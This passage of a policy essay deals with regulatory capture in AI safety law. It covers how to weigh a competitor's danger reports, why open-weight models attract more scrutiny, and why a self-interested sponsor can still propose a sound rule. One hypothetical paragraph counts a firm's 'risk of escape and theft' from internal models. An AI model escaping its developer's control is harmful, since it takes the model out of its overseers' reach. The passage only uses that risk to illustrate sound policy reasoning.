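Suppose an observer thinks a rival's model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If an independent tester would report a danger 90% of the time when the model is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safe, an alarming report should raise the observer's confidence that the model is dangerous to 90%. If a competitor would find something alarming to publish 90% of the time when the model is dangerous and 45% of the time when it is safe, its report should raise that confidence only to 67%. The competitor's report is still evidence, and it deserves more weight once others confirm it, as government testers and private firms broadly did with GLM-5.3.

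Anyone can download an open-weight model and search for faults, while a closed developer's internal models are visible mainly to its own staff. Researchers will therefore find more evidence of danger in open weights even if the internal models are just as dangerous, and legislators who follow the published evidence will tend to regulate open weights first. Closed developers can benefit from this without any company planning it. Evaluators embedded at closed developers would help correct this imbalance in evidence if they could publish their findings and the company couldn't choose only friendly ones.

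According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI & Society* that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit them for economic or political advantage. This argument deserves to be taken seriously because the evidence is uneven and because legislators find it hard to vote against safety, even when they can't judge whether a measure provides any. But Wei and colleagues' experts worried most about rules that are absent, weak or skewed, so rejecting safety rules whenever a large company supports them could produce the outcome they feared.

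### Opponents have interests too

Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai have a commercial interest in open models. Google and OpenAI would have had to pay for the evaluations in the Massachusetts proposal. Investors also have money at stake, and Amodei says one threatened Anthropic in 2024 to get it to oppose SB 1047 completely.

If self-interest disqualified Anthropic's case for a rule, it would also disqualify Nvidia's case against it, and few well-informed people would be left to consult. Opposition from companies that would have to pay is weak evidence that a rule is unfair, because they would probably oppose a fair one too. A critic who applies the cost-incidence test and trusts the opponents because they would bear the cost makes the same mistake in reverse.

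Companies probably get involved in nearly every debate about AI rules. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that matched known patterns of corporate capture. The count can't show how much any law changed as a result, but it suggests that it's unrealistic to wait for a rule that no interested company has tried to influence.

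Statements against a company's interest, such as Z.ai's support for a stricter threshold for open weights, should count for more, whichever side they help. Legislators can also ask each company what evidence would change its mind, then have someone else collect it.

### When a selfish sponsor is right

Even if Fern's proposal is as selfish as its critics think, Gorse still has 8 points of misuse risk, and a rule that cut them to 4 would make the public safer. Rejecting the rule to punish Fern for seeking to profit from it would leave people exposed to that danger.

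One good reason to hesitate is that regulating only Gorse could drive customers to Fern, which might spend the extra revenue on more capable internal models. If that raised Fern's risk of escape and theft from 8 points to 10, the total would still fall from 18 points to 16. If Fern's risk rose to 13, the total would be 19, and the rule would have made things worse. This objection rests on the rule's likely effects, so it would be just as strong if Fern were entirely sincere.

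Motive matters more when a proposal leaves important details for later, because legislators can't judge it by its requirements alone and have to guess how the company will want to fill in the rest. For checking evaluators' qualifications, Anthropic's June framework listed both licensing and lighter methods. For enforcement, it listed both direct action by an agency and action through the courts. Anthropic's October draft took the lighter option in both cases. Someone who had doubted the company's willingness to accept strict enforcement would have predicted this better than someone who had read only the framework.

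A selfish sponsor is also likely to lobby for exemptions once a rule affects its own products, and to oppose updates that would cover its newer models. Legislators can guard against this without rejecting the rule if they specify the enforcement powers in the text, have an independent body update the thresholds, and pass a rule on internal models at the same time.
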